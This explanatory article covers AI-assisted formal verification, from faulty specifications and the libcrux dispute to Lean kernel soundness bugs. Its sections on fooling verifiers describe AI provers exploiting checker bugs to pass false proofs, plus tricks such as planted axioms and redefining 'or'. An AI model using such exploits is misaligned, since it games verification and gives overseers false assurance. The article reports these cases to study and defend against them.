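Size does not cleanly separate mathematics from program verification, though. The company Math Inc produced a machine-checked proof about sphere packing, a problem in pure mathematics, that took hundreds of thousands of lines. Keeping track of so many definitions and lemmas probably posed many of the same problems as verifying a large program. Proofs about some software also need advanced mathematics. For example, the proofs for SampCert use Fourier analysis and theorems from Mathlib.

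In early results, training models specially to write proofs helped only a little with proofs about programs. Ganguly and colleagues collected scores showing that these specialised models solved 15.9% to 24.3% of Verina's proof tasks, compared with 10.6% to 19.6% for general language models. On NTP4VC, the specialised models scored at most 3.0%.

Newer systems do well in both mathematics and program verification. EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, and nearly all of NTP4VC. Aleph scored 99.4% on PutnamBench and 94% on VeriSoftBench. Methods can also transfer between the two fields. *Lean Refactor* (2026) reports that a technique for shortening proofs, developed on competition mathematics, shortened Verina proofs by an average of 53.5%. That test covered only 15 theorems, all from tasks that a simple solver had completed.

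These results show that one system can be good at both mathematics and software, but not that practice in mathematics made it good at software. EasyProver and Aleph may have succeeded because of general improvements in language models and better tools for working with Lean. The clearest evidence of a remaining gap is that EasyProver proved 99.6% of the Putnam problems but only 52.7% of the statements about translated Rust programs. The Rust statements were new, whereas competition problems and their solutions circulate widely, and Ganguly and colleagues can't rule out that Fable 5 was trained on some of them.

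A success rate on fixed statements is also weak evidence of how well a prover would handle constant revision. The Lean project's presentation gives the example of SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library, whose engineers are rewriting it in Rust, so the verification has to keep up with changing code. To measure this, a benchmark would have to change the code or the specification after the first proof and record how long the AI takes to repair the proof.

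## How can a verified program still behave badly?

A valid proof shows that a mathematical description of a program meets a specification. Even if the proof checker works correctly, the specification may not express what its author wanted, or it may omit something important, such as a limit on running time. The description may also differ from the code that runs.

### Weak and vacuous specifications

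A specification for the larger of two numbers, x and y, accepts x + y if it omits the clause that the result must equal x or y. Badly chosen logic can also let a specification accept wrong programs. The correct program satisfies "if x ≤ y, the result is y", but so does a program that always returns y, because the specification requires nothing when x is greater.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic example. The task is to decide whether an array is a rotated version of a sorted one, such as 3, 4, 1, 2. The draft specification requires the array to have this form if the program returns true. A program that always returns false meets this requirement without looking at the array. The specification should instead require the program to return true if and only if the array has this form.

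A *vacuous* specification is the extreme case, because every program meets it. An impossible precondition has this effect. Suppose the precondition in the running example is "x < y and y < x". The claim to be proved is then:

for every x and y, if x < y and y < x, then f(x, y) is the larger of x and y

No pair of numbers satisfies the precondition, so the claim is true for any program f, including one that always returns 7. Someone could write a contradiction like this by accident, because two incompatible assumptions are much harder to notice in a long list.

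A precondition can also be possible to satisfy but too narrow. A sorting routine in Yueyang Feng's *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026) has a precondition requiring the array to contain at least one element. A proof that relies on this precondition doesn't cover empty arrays, which a real program may well encounter.

Some verifiers also let users check only *partial correctness*, which means that the result meets the specification if the program finishes. A program that loops forever is partially correct for every specification. Velvet, the verifier that Feng and colleagues use, can check either partial correctness or total correctness, which also requires the program to finish.

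### How often are specifications wrong?

Verina and CLEVER, two of the benchmarks of verified programming described earlier, come with specifications that people wrote and reviewed. Feng reports that random testing flagged 13 of the 188 Verina tasks and 18 of the 104 CLEVER tasks that the group tested, about 10% overall. Here are some of the faults:

| Task | Correct answer | Wrong answer that the specification allows | Reason |
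|---|---|---|---|
| Find the last position of 0 in an empty array | −1 (absent) | 0 or −2 | nothing limits the result to valid positions or −1 |
| Write 0 in binary between two copies of "db" | db0db | db/db | "/" also counts as the digit 0 |
| Change one element of an array to 60 | an array of the same length | an array with an extra element | nothing fixes the length |

The first two faults depend on details of Lean. If a specification looks up a position beyond the end of an array of integers, Lean returns 0 instead of an error. An answer of position 0 therefore appears to point at a 0 even when the array is empty. In the binary task, the specification turns a character into a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". Lean's natural numbers can't go below zero, so any character with a smaller code, such as "/", becomes 0. A reader who knows what the specification is supposed to mean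 could easily overlook either problem.

The 10% figure combines two rates, 7% for Verina and 17% for CLEVER. In their paper on the same work, Feng and colleagues give 11.2% for CLEVER because they divide by all 161 specifications, including 57 that they couldn't convert for testing. In their breakdown, 16 of the 18 CLEVER faults are specifications that are too weak, and one is a specification that may be incorrect in another way. The remaining fault is in the reference program, which calculates a running maximum but starts from 0, so it gives a wrong answer when a list begins with a negative number.

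Verina's developers have acknowledged and fixed nearly all the faults reported to them, and CLEVER's have acknowledged all 18. Colleagues had already reviewed CLEVER's specifications, so these mistakes weren't due to carelessness. The fault rate for large programs could be higher, because these tasks are only short functions, or lower, because a large program's specification tends to get more scrutiny over the years.

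AI-written specifications may now be about as reliable as human-written ones on such tasks. Feng and colleagues had a language model write specifications for 188 Verina tasks from the English descriptions. They judged 183 to be correct or defensible, 2 too strict, and 3 wrong. By the same standard, they found 16 of the human-written specifications faulty. However, they were judging their own system, and they acknowledge that models may have seen these benchmarks in training.

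### Testing a specification

Random testing usually looks for errors in a program, but it can also look for errors in a specification. Feng's method needs a few test cases, each with an input i and its intended output o. For each test case, it checks three conditions:

- pre(i): the input satisfies the precondition.
- post(i, o): the specification allows the intended output.
- for every o′ ≠ o, not post(i, o′): the specification rules out all other outputs.

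Without its third clause, the specification in the running example is too weak. In the test case (1, 1) with intended output 1, the input passes because there is no precondition, and the intended output passes because it is at least 1. But 2 is also at least 1, so the specification allows a wrong output. A specification with an impossible precondition fails the input check in every test case, because no input can satisfy it.

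The tester can't try every wrong output, and random ones rarely help. In the binary task, a random string almost never begins and ends with "db". So the tester also makes small changes to the intended output, such as adding 1 to a number, replacing a character or inserting an element. Changing one character of "db0db" is enough to find "db/db".

This method found the 13 Verina faults in only 9 minutes of testing. Nik Swamy and Shuvendu Lahiri developed another method, small proof-oriented tests, in which a verifier must prove the intended output from the specification alone, without running any code. For a sorting routine, the verifier must prove that the input [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. If the specification also allows [1, 2, 3, 10], no such proof exists. According to Feng, this works well in Dafny, where solvers handle most of the reasoning. In Lean, however, a budget that would cover dozens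 of these tests in Dafny barely covered three or four.

Random testing still misses many errors. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, seven faulty specifications got past a language model acting as a reviewer, and testing caught two of them. The three specifications that remained wrong were all too strict in unusual cases. In one, the model had also applied an input limit to the output. None of the test cases broke these extra limits, so testing couldn't reveal the problem.

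The check for other outputs also assumes that each input has only one correct answer. If a program has to separate the numbers below 10 from the rest and may list each group in any order, a good specification will fail the check. Feng suggests letting the user state which answers count as equivalent. Someone also has to supply the intended outputs, although most people would find it easier to confirm that [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3] than to read the formal specification.

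### Writing the specification twice

Another way to find errors is to have two people or systems write the specification independently, then try to prove that the versions are equivalent. For the running example, a second author might write:

f(x, y) = (x + y + |x − y|) / 2

Adding the difference between two numbers to their sum gives twice the larger, so the formula is equivalent to the full three-clause specification. It isn't equivalent to the two-clause version, which allows 2 for the input (1, 1), while the formula gives 1.

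Feng and colleagues compared their generated specifications with Verina's. The prover Aristotle established that 150 of the 188 pairs were equivalent, and the researchers inspected the rest by hand. The comparison took about 8 hours of computation and helped raise the number of known faults in Verina from 13 to 16. Such a comparison can reveal that a specification is too strict even when no test case does, but it misses errors that both specifications share, a particular risk when the same language model wrote both. Some disagreements result from an ambiguous request, as in three of the Verina tasks, so somebody still has to decide what the user meant.

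### Comparing the program with its specification

A program also provides information about what its specification should contain. *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) describes ProofRover, a tool that uses this information to repair both the program and the specification. A language model writes the two from the same English request, and ProofRover looks for where they disagree. It can also use tests, which the developer may mark as trusted.

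In one example, the request is to find the first odd number in an array. The program returns that number's position, or −1 if there is none. The specification requires the result always to be the position of an odd number, which is impossible for the array 2, 2, 4, so verification fails. ProofRover keeps what the program and specification have in common, such as the requirement that all numbers before the returned position be even, and changes as little else as possible. It weakens the specification so that the number at the returned position has to be odd only if that position exists.

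A cruder repair would replace the specification with "true", which every program satisfies. A trusted test can prevent this. If the test requires the result for the array 2, 3, 4 to be at least 0, the tool rejects the repair because that requirement doesn't follow from "true". The test would also show that the more careful repair is still too weak, because a program that always returns −1 satisfies the repaired specification but fails the test.

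Mirchev and colleagues report that the method increases the share of generated programs that pass verification. But a program that satisfies its specification can still be wrong if the specification doesn't match the request. ProofRover therefore translates the final specification back into English for the developer to check, but this translation could introduce errors.

Astrogator, a system for checking AI-written scripts that configure computers, asks the user to approve a formal query and checks the script against it. The query language resembles English, so an administrator can read it without training in logic and doesn't have to rely on a translation that may not match the formal text. However, somebody has to design a suitable language for each area of use.

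### Proofs about something other than the running program

Even with a good specification, a verified program can behave badly if the proof describes a different program from the one that runs. Suppose the running example is written as "if x − y ≥ 0 then x else y", with a valid proof that it is correct for ordinary integers. The finished program, however, stores x, y and their difference as unsigned 32-bit numbers, which can't be negative. For x = 1 and y = 2, the subtraction wraps round to 4,294,967,295, so the program returns 1 instead of 2.

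The code around a verified program can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte returns the original. This theorem alone would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, but lean-zip has further proofs about its compression methods.

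The tester removed the proofs and documentation so that the AI agent looking for faults wouldn't know that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, more than 105 million runs in all, and used other tools to detect memory errors. It found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two other faults:

- The part of the library that reads ZIP archives had no proofs. It believed whatever size an archive declared for its contents, so a file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes, and the program would run out of memory and crash.
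- The Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, miscalculated how much memory to reserve. For an array of n bytes, it reserved 24 + n. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program may then write far more than 23 bytes into the space. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, when a fix was awaiting approval.

The first fault shows that proofs can cover only part of a program, and the second affects even code with a complete proof. The absence of memory faults elsewhere is encouraging, mostly as evidence that Lean is a safe language. Tools that look for crashes and memory errors might not detect incorrect output.

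An earlier test of CompCert, the verified C compiler that Leroy developed, had a similar result. Yang and colleagues used Csmith, which generates random C code, to look for errors in compilers. According to the lean-zip article, they found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisation steps but did find some in its unverified front end, which processes the source code first.

### The dispute over libcrux

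Cryptographic libraries also combine verified and unverified code, and users may not know which is which. libcrux, a library by the company Cryspen, has machine-checked proofs for some of its parts. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes marketing that promised "the highest level of assurance". In November 2025, a user discovered that libcrux could generate different keys from the same starting value on different computers. Some processors lack special instructions for SHA-3, a function used in generating keys, and libcrux's replacement for them, which had no proof, contained an error.

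*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 faults in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related encryption library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another involved a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs. The code was supposed to stop when the counter reached 2⁹⁶ − 1, a value too large for a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would return to zero, and the library would reuse values that must be unique for the encryption to be secure.

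Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who had introduced the SHA-3 error, replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He argued that the guarantees cover only the verified parts, which the documentation identifies, and that the rest needs testing and review like any other software. He compared libcrux with HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years of use, most of the faults people found in HACL\* were in its 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code, but twice the specifications themselves were wrong. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

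Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) responded with three. The clearest concerns ML-KEM, an encryption standard that compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them. To expand a compressed number y, a program has to multiply it by 3,329, divide by 2ᵈ, and round to the nearest whole number. Adding half the divisor before dividing and rounding down has the same effect:

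⌊(3329 · y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The formal specification of expansion added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. 1,664 is the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

The program used the correct formula, so it didn't meet its incorrect specification, and an attempt to prove that it did would have failed. Nobody noticed because the project's settings made the proof tool treat the relevant file as correct without checking it. Another specification left out a step of the encryption, although the program included it. The third fault was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit. The default settings also skipped checking this lemma because the check was slow.

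These three faults therefore show that some of the advertised proofs didn't exist, not that valid proofs let a wrong program through. Bhargavan replied that every change has to pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software found nothing in the project that switched on the slow checks. A program search would have the same problem if its verifier skipped difficult candidates and reported them as accepted.

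Symbolic Software has since released a competitor to hpke-rs, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but anyone can check the error in the formula. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. He thinks the projects differ in how clearly they document what they have proved and in whether they run the proofs automatically.

Even a complete set of proofs for libcrux would cover only a translated model of the program. The Hax tool converts the Rust code into F\*, a language for writing proofs, and Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) criticises gaps in this process. Testing the finished program against the properties proved about the model can help protect against such gaps. *Agentic Proof and Property-Based Testing via Property-Templates in Data-Intensive Computing* (2026) recommends combining proofs with tests, because a proof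 covers every input to the model, while a test uses the real system but covers only some inputs. Running libcrux on more kinds of processor could have revealed the SHA-3 error without any proof.

### Time, memory and secrecy

A program can also return the right result every time and still be unusable or insecure. The usual specification of sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input. Feng points out that any sorting algorithm can meet this specification. That flexibility is normally an advantage, but it also allows bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. For 20 different numbers, this takes an average of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles, or 77 years at a billion shuffles a second. According to Feng and colleagues, neither Verina nor CLEVER limits how a program's running time may grow with its input.

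Running time can also reveal secrets. Suppose x is a secret 32-bit number, and the program "if x ≤ y then y else x" takes slightly longer when x is greater. An attacker who can choose y and measure the time, but can't see the result, learns from each run whether x is greater than y. By halving the range of possible values each time, the attacker can find x in 32 runs. A specification that rules this out has to compare pairs of runs:

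for every x, x′ and y, time(x, y) = time(x′, y)

No condition on the result of a single run can express this.

Programmers usually try to prevent such leaks by writing code that takes the same path whatever the secret is. Bhargavan warns that compilers sometimes reintroduce branches that depend on the secret, and that Cryspen doesn't prove its compiled programs free of such leaks. One solution is to write the code directly in assembly language. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an assembly implementation with proofs that it follows its specification and protects against timing attacks. PQShield reports that it is as fast as unverified code optimised for the same processors.

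## Can the verifier itself be fooled?

In most of the failures described so far, the proof checker worked correctly and the fault lay in what people had asked it to check. But a checker is also a program, and it can have bugs of its own. In a modern proof assistant such as Lean, the trusted base, meaning everything that a verdict relies on, has five main layers, besides the operating system and the hardware:

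| Layer | What it does | Possible result of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | sets the rules of proof | the rules allow a contradiction |
| Axioms | provide starting points that need no proof | one false axiom can prove anything |
| Kernel | checks that each step follows the rules | a step that breaks the rules passes |
| Front end | translates what people write into the core logic | the proof is about a different statement |
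| Compiler and runtime | run the checker, and sometimes calculations inside proofs | a wrong calculation counts as a proof |

Faults in the first three layers are especially serious because, in standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement. A search that can prove False, the statement that is never true, can also prove the false claim that x + y is the larger of x and y. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaborative Lean project, defines a *soundness bug* as a bug in the kernel that allows such proofs.

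### A small kernel

Proof assistants contain too much code for anyone to trust all of it. In the early 1970s, Robin Milner and his collaborators at Stanford and Edinburgh dealt with this problem in a system called LCF. In LCF, a theorem is a value of a special data type, and the only way to create one is to call a function that implements a rule of the logic. One such function takes the theorems "A" and "A implies B" and returns the theorem "B".

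Users can write programs as complex as they like to search for proofs, but those programs have to create theorems through the same few functions, which implement the rules and form the kernel. A mistake in a search program may stop it from finding a proof, but can't make it produce a false theorem. Only the kernel and the compiler it depends on need to be correct.

The proof assistants HOL and Isabelle follow this design. Lean uses a variant in which tactics build a complete proof and the kernel then checks it. Storing the proof takes memory, but it lets a different checker verify the same proof later.

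### Ways around the kernel

A small kernel protects well against honest mistakes but less well against deliberate tricks. Lean is a programming language, so a file that contains a proof can also contain programs.

The simplest way to fool the verifier is to add an axiom. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" for missing proofs, which lets people work on one part of a long proof at a time. Because "sorry" relies on an axiom that proves any statement, Lean normally shows a warning. A file can also declare its own axiom, even a false one such as "x + y is the larger of x and y".

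Proof assistants also let expert users bypass some checks. One Lean option turns off the kernel's check. Another feature, *native evaluation*, runs a long calculation as compiled code and accepts the result, because the kernel would take much longer to check it step by step. This adds the compiler and every hand-optimised replacement for a library function to the trusted base. ACL2, an older system, lets users mark code as trusted, and a user who misuses this can prove that 1 + 1 = 3.

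A third danger is code that runs while Lean reads the file. Such code can add a theorem without sending it to the kernel, or change how Lean interprets the statement. If it redefined "or" so that "A or B" was always true, the third clause of the running example would become worthless, though its text would look the same. According to Lean's manual, malicious code could take over the user's computer, after which no further check could be trusted.

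Finally, the fault can be in the supporting software, as with the memory error that the lean-zip test found in Lean's runtime. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The proof exploited an error in a low-level function that extracts part of a text string, and the kernel was not at fault.

### How common are soundness bugs?

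The developers of Agda, a proof assistant, use the label "false" for reports of bugs that let users prove False. In early 2026, 83 reports had this label, and 9 of them were still open. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Lean used to have a better record. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3 during its entire release history. The kernel of Lean 4 has had several, and a run of them came to light in the summer of 2026:

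- On July 22, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.
- On July 28, Lean fixed another bug, which a supposed disproof of a famous conjecture had exploited.
- On August 10, Lean listed 12 changes to make the kernel safer. Five of them fixed soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixed a possible one.
- Version 4.34.0 then fixed three soundness issues that OpenAI had reported after adversarial testing with AI, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) recounts. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two different proofs of False.

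The discoveries that summer were probably due to AI systems becoming good enough to find existing bugs, rather than to Lean's kernel becoming much worse. The number of known bugs depends on how hard people have looked as well as on how many exist, so Lean 3's clean record is weaker evidence than it once seemed.

### Why a search is harder on a verifier than a person

Lean's manual distinguishes honest from malicious proofs. An honest author may make mistakes but wants a valid proof, and the check marks in Lean's editor are enough for them. The manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, even if nobody intended any harm.

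This classification makes sense because of how a search works. A mathematician who accidentally proves something absurd will suspect a bug and probably report it, but a search that relies only on the verdict tries a huge number of candidates and keeps whatever passes. It may therefore return a proof that exploits a fault most people would never encounter. The risk is greatest for statements that are false or very hard to prove, because few or none of the candidates will be genuine proofs. If developers also use the verdict as a training reward, an exploit that works once becomes more likely to appear again.

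### Measured cases

In 2025, the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reported a case of a language model using such tricks to cheat on benchmarks, though Baliuka (2026) wrote on a forum for Lean users in February 2026 that he wasn't aware of any. Their 7-billion-parameter model had found a command that could leave a gap in a proof without causing the usual warning about "sorry". *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three of the model's published solutions that relied on this bug, which Lean's developers fixed in version 4.20.0.

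Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often this happens. They ran the same model on 659 problems from PutnamBench, using an older version of Lean that still had the bug. One method sampled whole proofs. The other was a tree search that used Lean's verdicts to decide where to look next. The researchers then had Lean list the axioms behind every proof it had accepted, and removed any that depended on "sorry":

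| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before audit | After audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Quadrupling the number of sampling attempts added one genuine solution and four false ones. Without the audit, the tree search at 128 attempts would have seemed to solve 44 problems instead of 25. An ordinary text search for "sorry" had missed all the false proofs.

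The behavior was specific to one model and one kind of problem. Vamshi and Yang found no such proofs from two other models, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, and none from the DeepSeek model on easier competition problems or on physics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns that provers "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", a stronger claim than these results support. But one model out of three shows that the danger is real, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which model would produce such proofs.

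Newer evaluations use stricter checkers and show a smaller effect. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested whether language models could settle 492 conjectures about number sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 147 with one strict checker, SafeVerify, and 144 with another, Comparator. The checkers disagreed about five conjectures whose formal statements were defective, and about two valid proofs that SafeVerify rejected because it ran out of resources.

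### Making cheating unprofitable in training

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write verified programs in Dafny and in Nagini, a verifier for Python. A model can cheat in this setting by changing the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it should prove. An audit therefore compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for unproved assumptions. Its result takes precedence over the verifier's:

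| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| program that verifies, but with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| no submission | −1.5 |
| proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

In the running example, a model might delete the third clause and submit x + y. Dafny would accept the program, but the model would score lower than if it had made an honest attempt and failed.

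Incomplete proofs earn credit for the share of the required facts that they establish. The researchers fix the list of facts beforehand so that a model can't earn credit by adding and proving trivial ones, such as the loop invariant "true".

This reward raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on writing code and proofs for DafnyBench from 66.1% to 93.5%, counting only programs that passed both the verifier and the audit. With a reward given only for complete success, the model reached 71.0%. But the audit can only detect the kinds of cheating it was designed for, so a proof that exploited a bug in Dafny itself would still receive the full reward.

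### Keeping the statement out of reach

An audit of axioms catches every case in Vamshi and Yang's table. It allows Lean's three standard axioms and rejects any proof that uses others. But it doesn't catch code that adds theorems behind the kernel's back or changes the meaning of the statement, and hostile code could tamper with the audit itself. Lean's developers therefore built *Comparator*, which handles a submission in four steps:

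1. A person writes the theorem's statement in a file that the search can't change.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a *sandbox*, an environment with no access to the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data, which leaves behind any code that ran during the build.
4. Outside the sandbox, it runs the whole proof through the kernel again. It accepts the proof only if the statement, including every definition it depends on, matches the trusted file and the proof uses only permitted axioms.

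The redefinition of "or" fails at the fourth step because the definition no longer matches. A theorem that never went through the kernel also fails, because Comparator checks everything from scratch. Comparator can't check proofs that use native evaluation, so the search has to avoid them.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, accepts only proofs that pass Comparator. The model works in one container, where it can run any command, and Comparator runs in another with a fresh copy of Lean. Neither container has internet access. That leaves the kernel, Comparator, its sandbox and the human-written statement in the trusted base.

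Strict checking takes time, which matters when a training run must check a very large number of proofs. *AXLE* (2026) describes a faster service that checks for forbidden axioms and changed statements but assumes that every theorem went through the kernel in the normal way. Its developers consider attacks that exploit this assumption rare in AI-generated proofs. That may be true of current models, but a training reward with this gap would encourage a model to find it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends the strictest available checks for training rewards.

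### Second kernels and verified checkers

Comparator can't protect against an error in the kernel itself. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* lists three remedies: checking the proof again with an independent verifier, proving the kernel correct, or keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect.

Lean has several independent kernels, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. Lean's developers run a public website where anyone can submit another kernel, because disagreements between kernels reveal bugs. Comparator can run nanoda alongside the official kernel.

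On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and both the official Lean kernel and nanoda accepted it. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 eventually turns any positive whole number into 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a missing check in the official kernel. Nanoda performed that check, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and had a separate bug, which its developer had since fixed. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

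An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof, so the second kernel was still useful. But a search could get past two kernels by exploiting a different bug in each, or a bug they might share. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

Proving a checker correct gives stronger assurance than running a second checker. Keel and CryptOpt's equivalence checker, both described earlier, have such proofs. So does Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light that runs on a verified compiler, so the proof covers the compiler too. Lean's logic is more complicated, and the lean4lean project is working towards a verified checker for it. A verified checker can still be wrong if its proof uses an inaccurate description of the logic or if the system that checked the proof is faulty.

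### Can the faults be repaired?

Some people argue that these weaknesses come from neglect rather than any fundamental difficulty. Lean's developers built it mainly for users who want valid proofs, so hostile input was never a priority. Most of the evidence supports this view. The developers issued a fix for the Collatz bug within an hour of Gopinathan's report, and the fault was in the program, not in Lean's logic. The bug that the DeepSeek model exploited is gone, and an axiom audit would have caught the false proofs anyway. Of the five soundness bugs in the August list, only two affected Comparator users.

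But more bugs are likely to turn up. Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, said of the Collatz case that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted in Openwall, 2026). The same ability helps developers find bugs first, as OpenAI's reports did, though new features can introduce more.

Noticing an exploit in time is the harder problem. People looked closely at Kumar's proof because refuting the Collatz conjecture would have been sensational, but a false proof that a sorting routine is correct would not attract that kind of attention.

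Storing proofs lets the people running the search correct old verdicts. After each kernel fix, they can recheck all earlier proofs, and any that depended on the bug will fail. Rechecking won't undo anything a wrongly accepted program has already done, or remove a habit that a model learned from a faulty reward.

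## What do undecidability and incompleteness rule out?

Some limits apply even to a verifier that has no faults. The best known is *Rice's theorem* (1953), which concerns *behavioural properties* of programs. These depend only on the result, if any, that a program returns for each input. For example, "returns the larger of x and y" is a behavioural property, while "contains no plus sign" is a property of the program's text, which a checker can settle by reading it. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless every program has the property or none does.

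### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program p stops on an input w. If a procedure H could always do this, someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if p stops, and stops if p runs forever. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it stops, and stops if H predicts that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

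Next, suppose that a verifier could decide, for every program, whether it returns the larger of x and y. Take any program p and any input w, and combine them into a new program:

1. Run p on w and ignore the result.
2. Return "if x ≤ y then y else x".

If p stops on w, the new program always returns the larger number. If p runs forever, the new program never reaches the second step, so it returns nothing. We could therefore use the verifier's verdict to determine whether p stops on w, which no procedure can do for every p and w.

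The same argument works for other behavioural properties. The second step can be any program that has the property, as long as a program that never returns anything lacks it. If a program that never returns anything has the property, the argument applies to the property's negation instead, because a procedure that decides one also decides the other.

Rice's theorem implies that for any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, no verifier can be sound, complete and certain to finish on every program. The theorem assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. It also concerns a single procedure for all programs, so it doesn't rule out proving a particular program correct.

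### Why a search can use an incomplete verifier

The eBPF verifier and the proof checkers described earlier give up completeness. A sound but incomplete verifier accepts no bad programs but rejects some good ones. Those rejections can be a serious problem for someone judging an existing program, but a search can look for a different program that does the same job. For example, it can return only the second step of the two-step program above.

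Alfonseca and colleagues made a similar argument that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never does anything unsafe. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied that their argument doesn't preclude practical work on the foundations of safety.

How much a search loses depends on the property. Suppose the rule is that a program must never perform a certain action, and the language provides that action only through one named instruction. Replacing every occurrence of that instruction with "stop" produces a program that obviously follows the rule. If the original program also followed the rule, it never reached the instruction, so the two programs behave identically. A search that can make this change therefore loses some program texts without losing any safe behaviour.

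The loss is real if the rule is that a program must always return a result. Suppose that a machine can list all the accepted programs as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and that each returns a number for every input. Define a function d by

d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1

The function d also has a result for every input, and a program can compute it by finding the nth accepted program and running it on n. But d differs from p₁ on input 1, from p₂ on input 2, and so on, so no accepted program computes it.

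This loss seems unimportant in practice. A program that finishes within a known time limit can include a timer that stops it at that limit, and a checker can then easily confirm that it finishes. If the verifier accepts such programs, the search loses only the functions that take longer to compute than any limit the verifier can handle.

### Safe programs without a proof

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that letting a verifier search for a proof forever still doesn't make it complete. The paper considers a gatekeeper that may read and run programs written in a language that can express any computation. The gatekeeper accepts a program once it finds a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence, such as a formal proof, that a fixed procedure can check. The check must always finish, but the certificate can be any length and the search can take any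 amount of time.

Pérez-Acle asks whether sound certificates could cover every program that breaks a rule, and whether they could cover every program that follows it:

| Rule | Every violation? | Every program that follows the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same sequence whatever the value of a secret bit | No | No |
| Eventually give a valid answer to every input | No | No |

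For the first rule, the certificate of a violation is the number of steps after which the forbidden action occurs, which anyone can check by running the program for that long. The program "run p on w, then perform the forbidden action" is safe exactly when p never stops on w. If every safe program had a certificate of safety, a machine could solve the halting problem by running p on w while searching for one for this program, since either p would stop or the search would succeed.

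Some such programs are short and easy to read. Pérez-Acle's example checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Certifying this program as safe would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproved.

When the certificates are proofs, this result is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. If a logic never proves an unsafe program safe, there are safe programs whose safety it can't prove. Adding the missing facts as axioms helps with particular programs, but there will be other safe programs that the enlarged logic can't prove safe.

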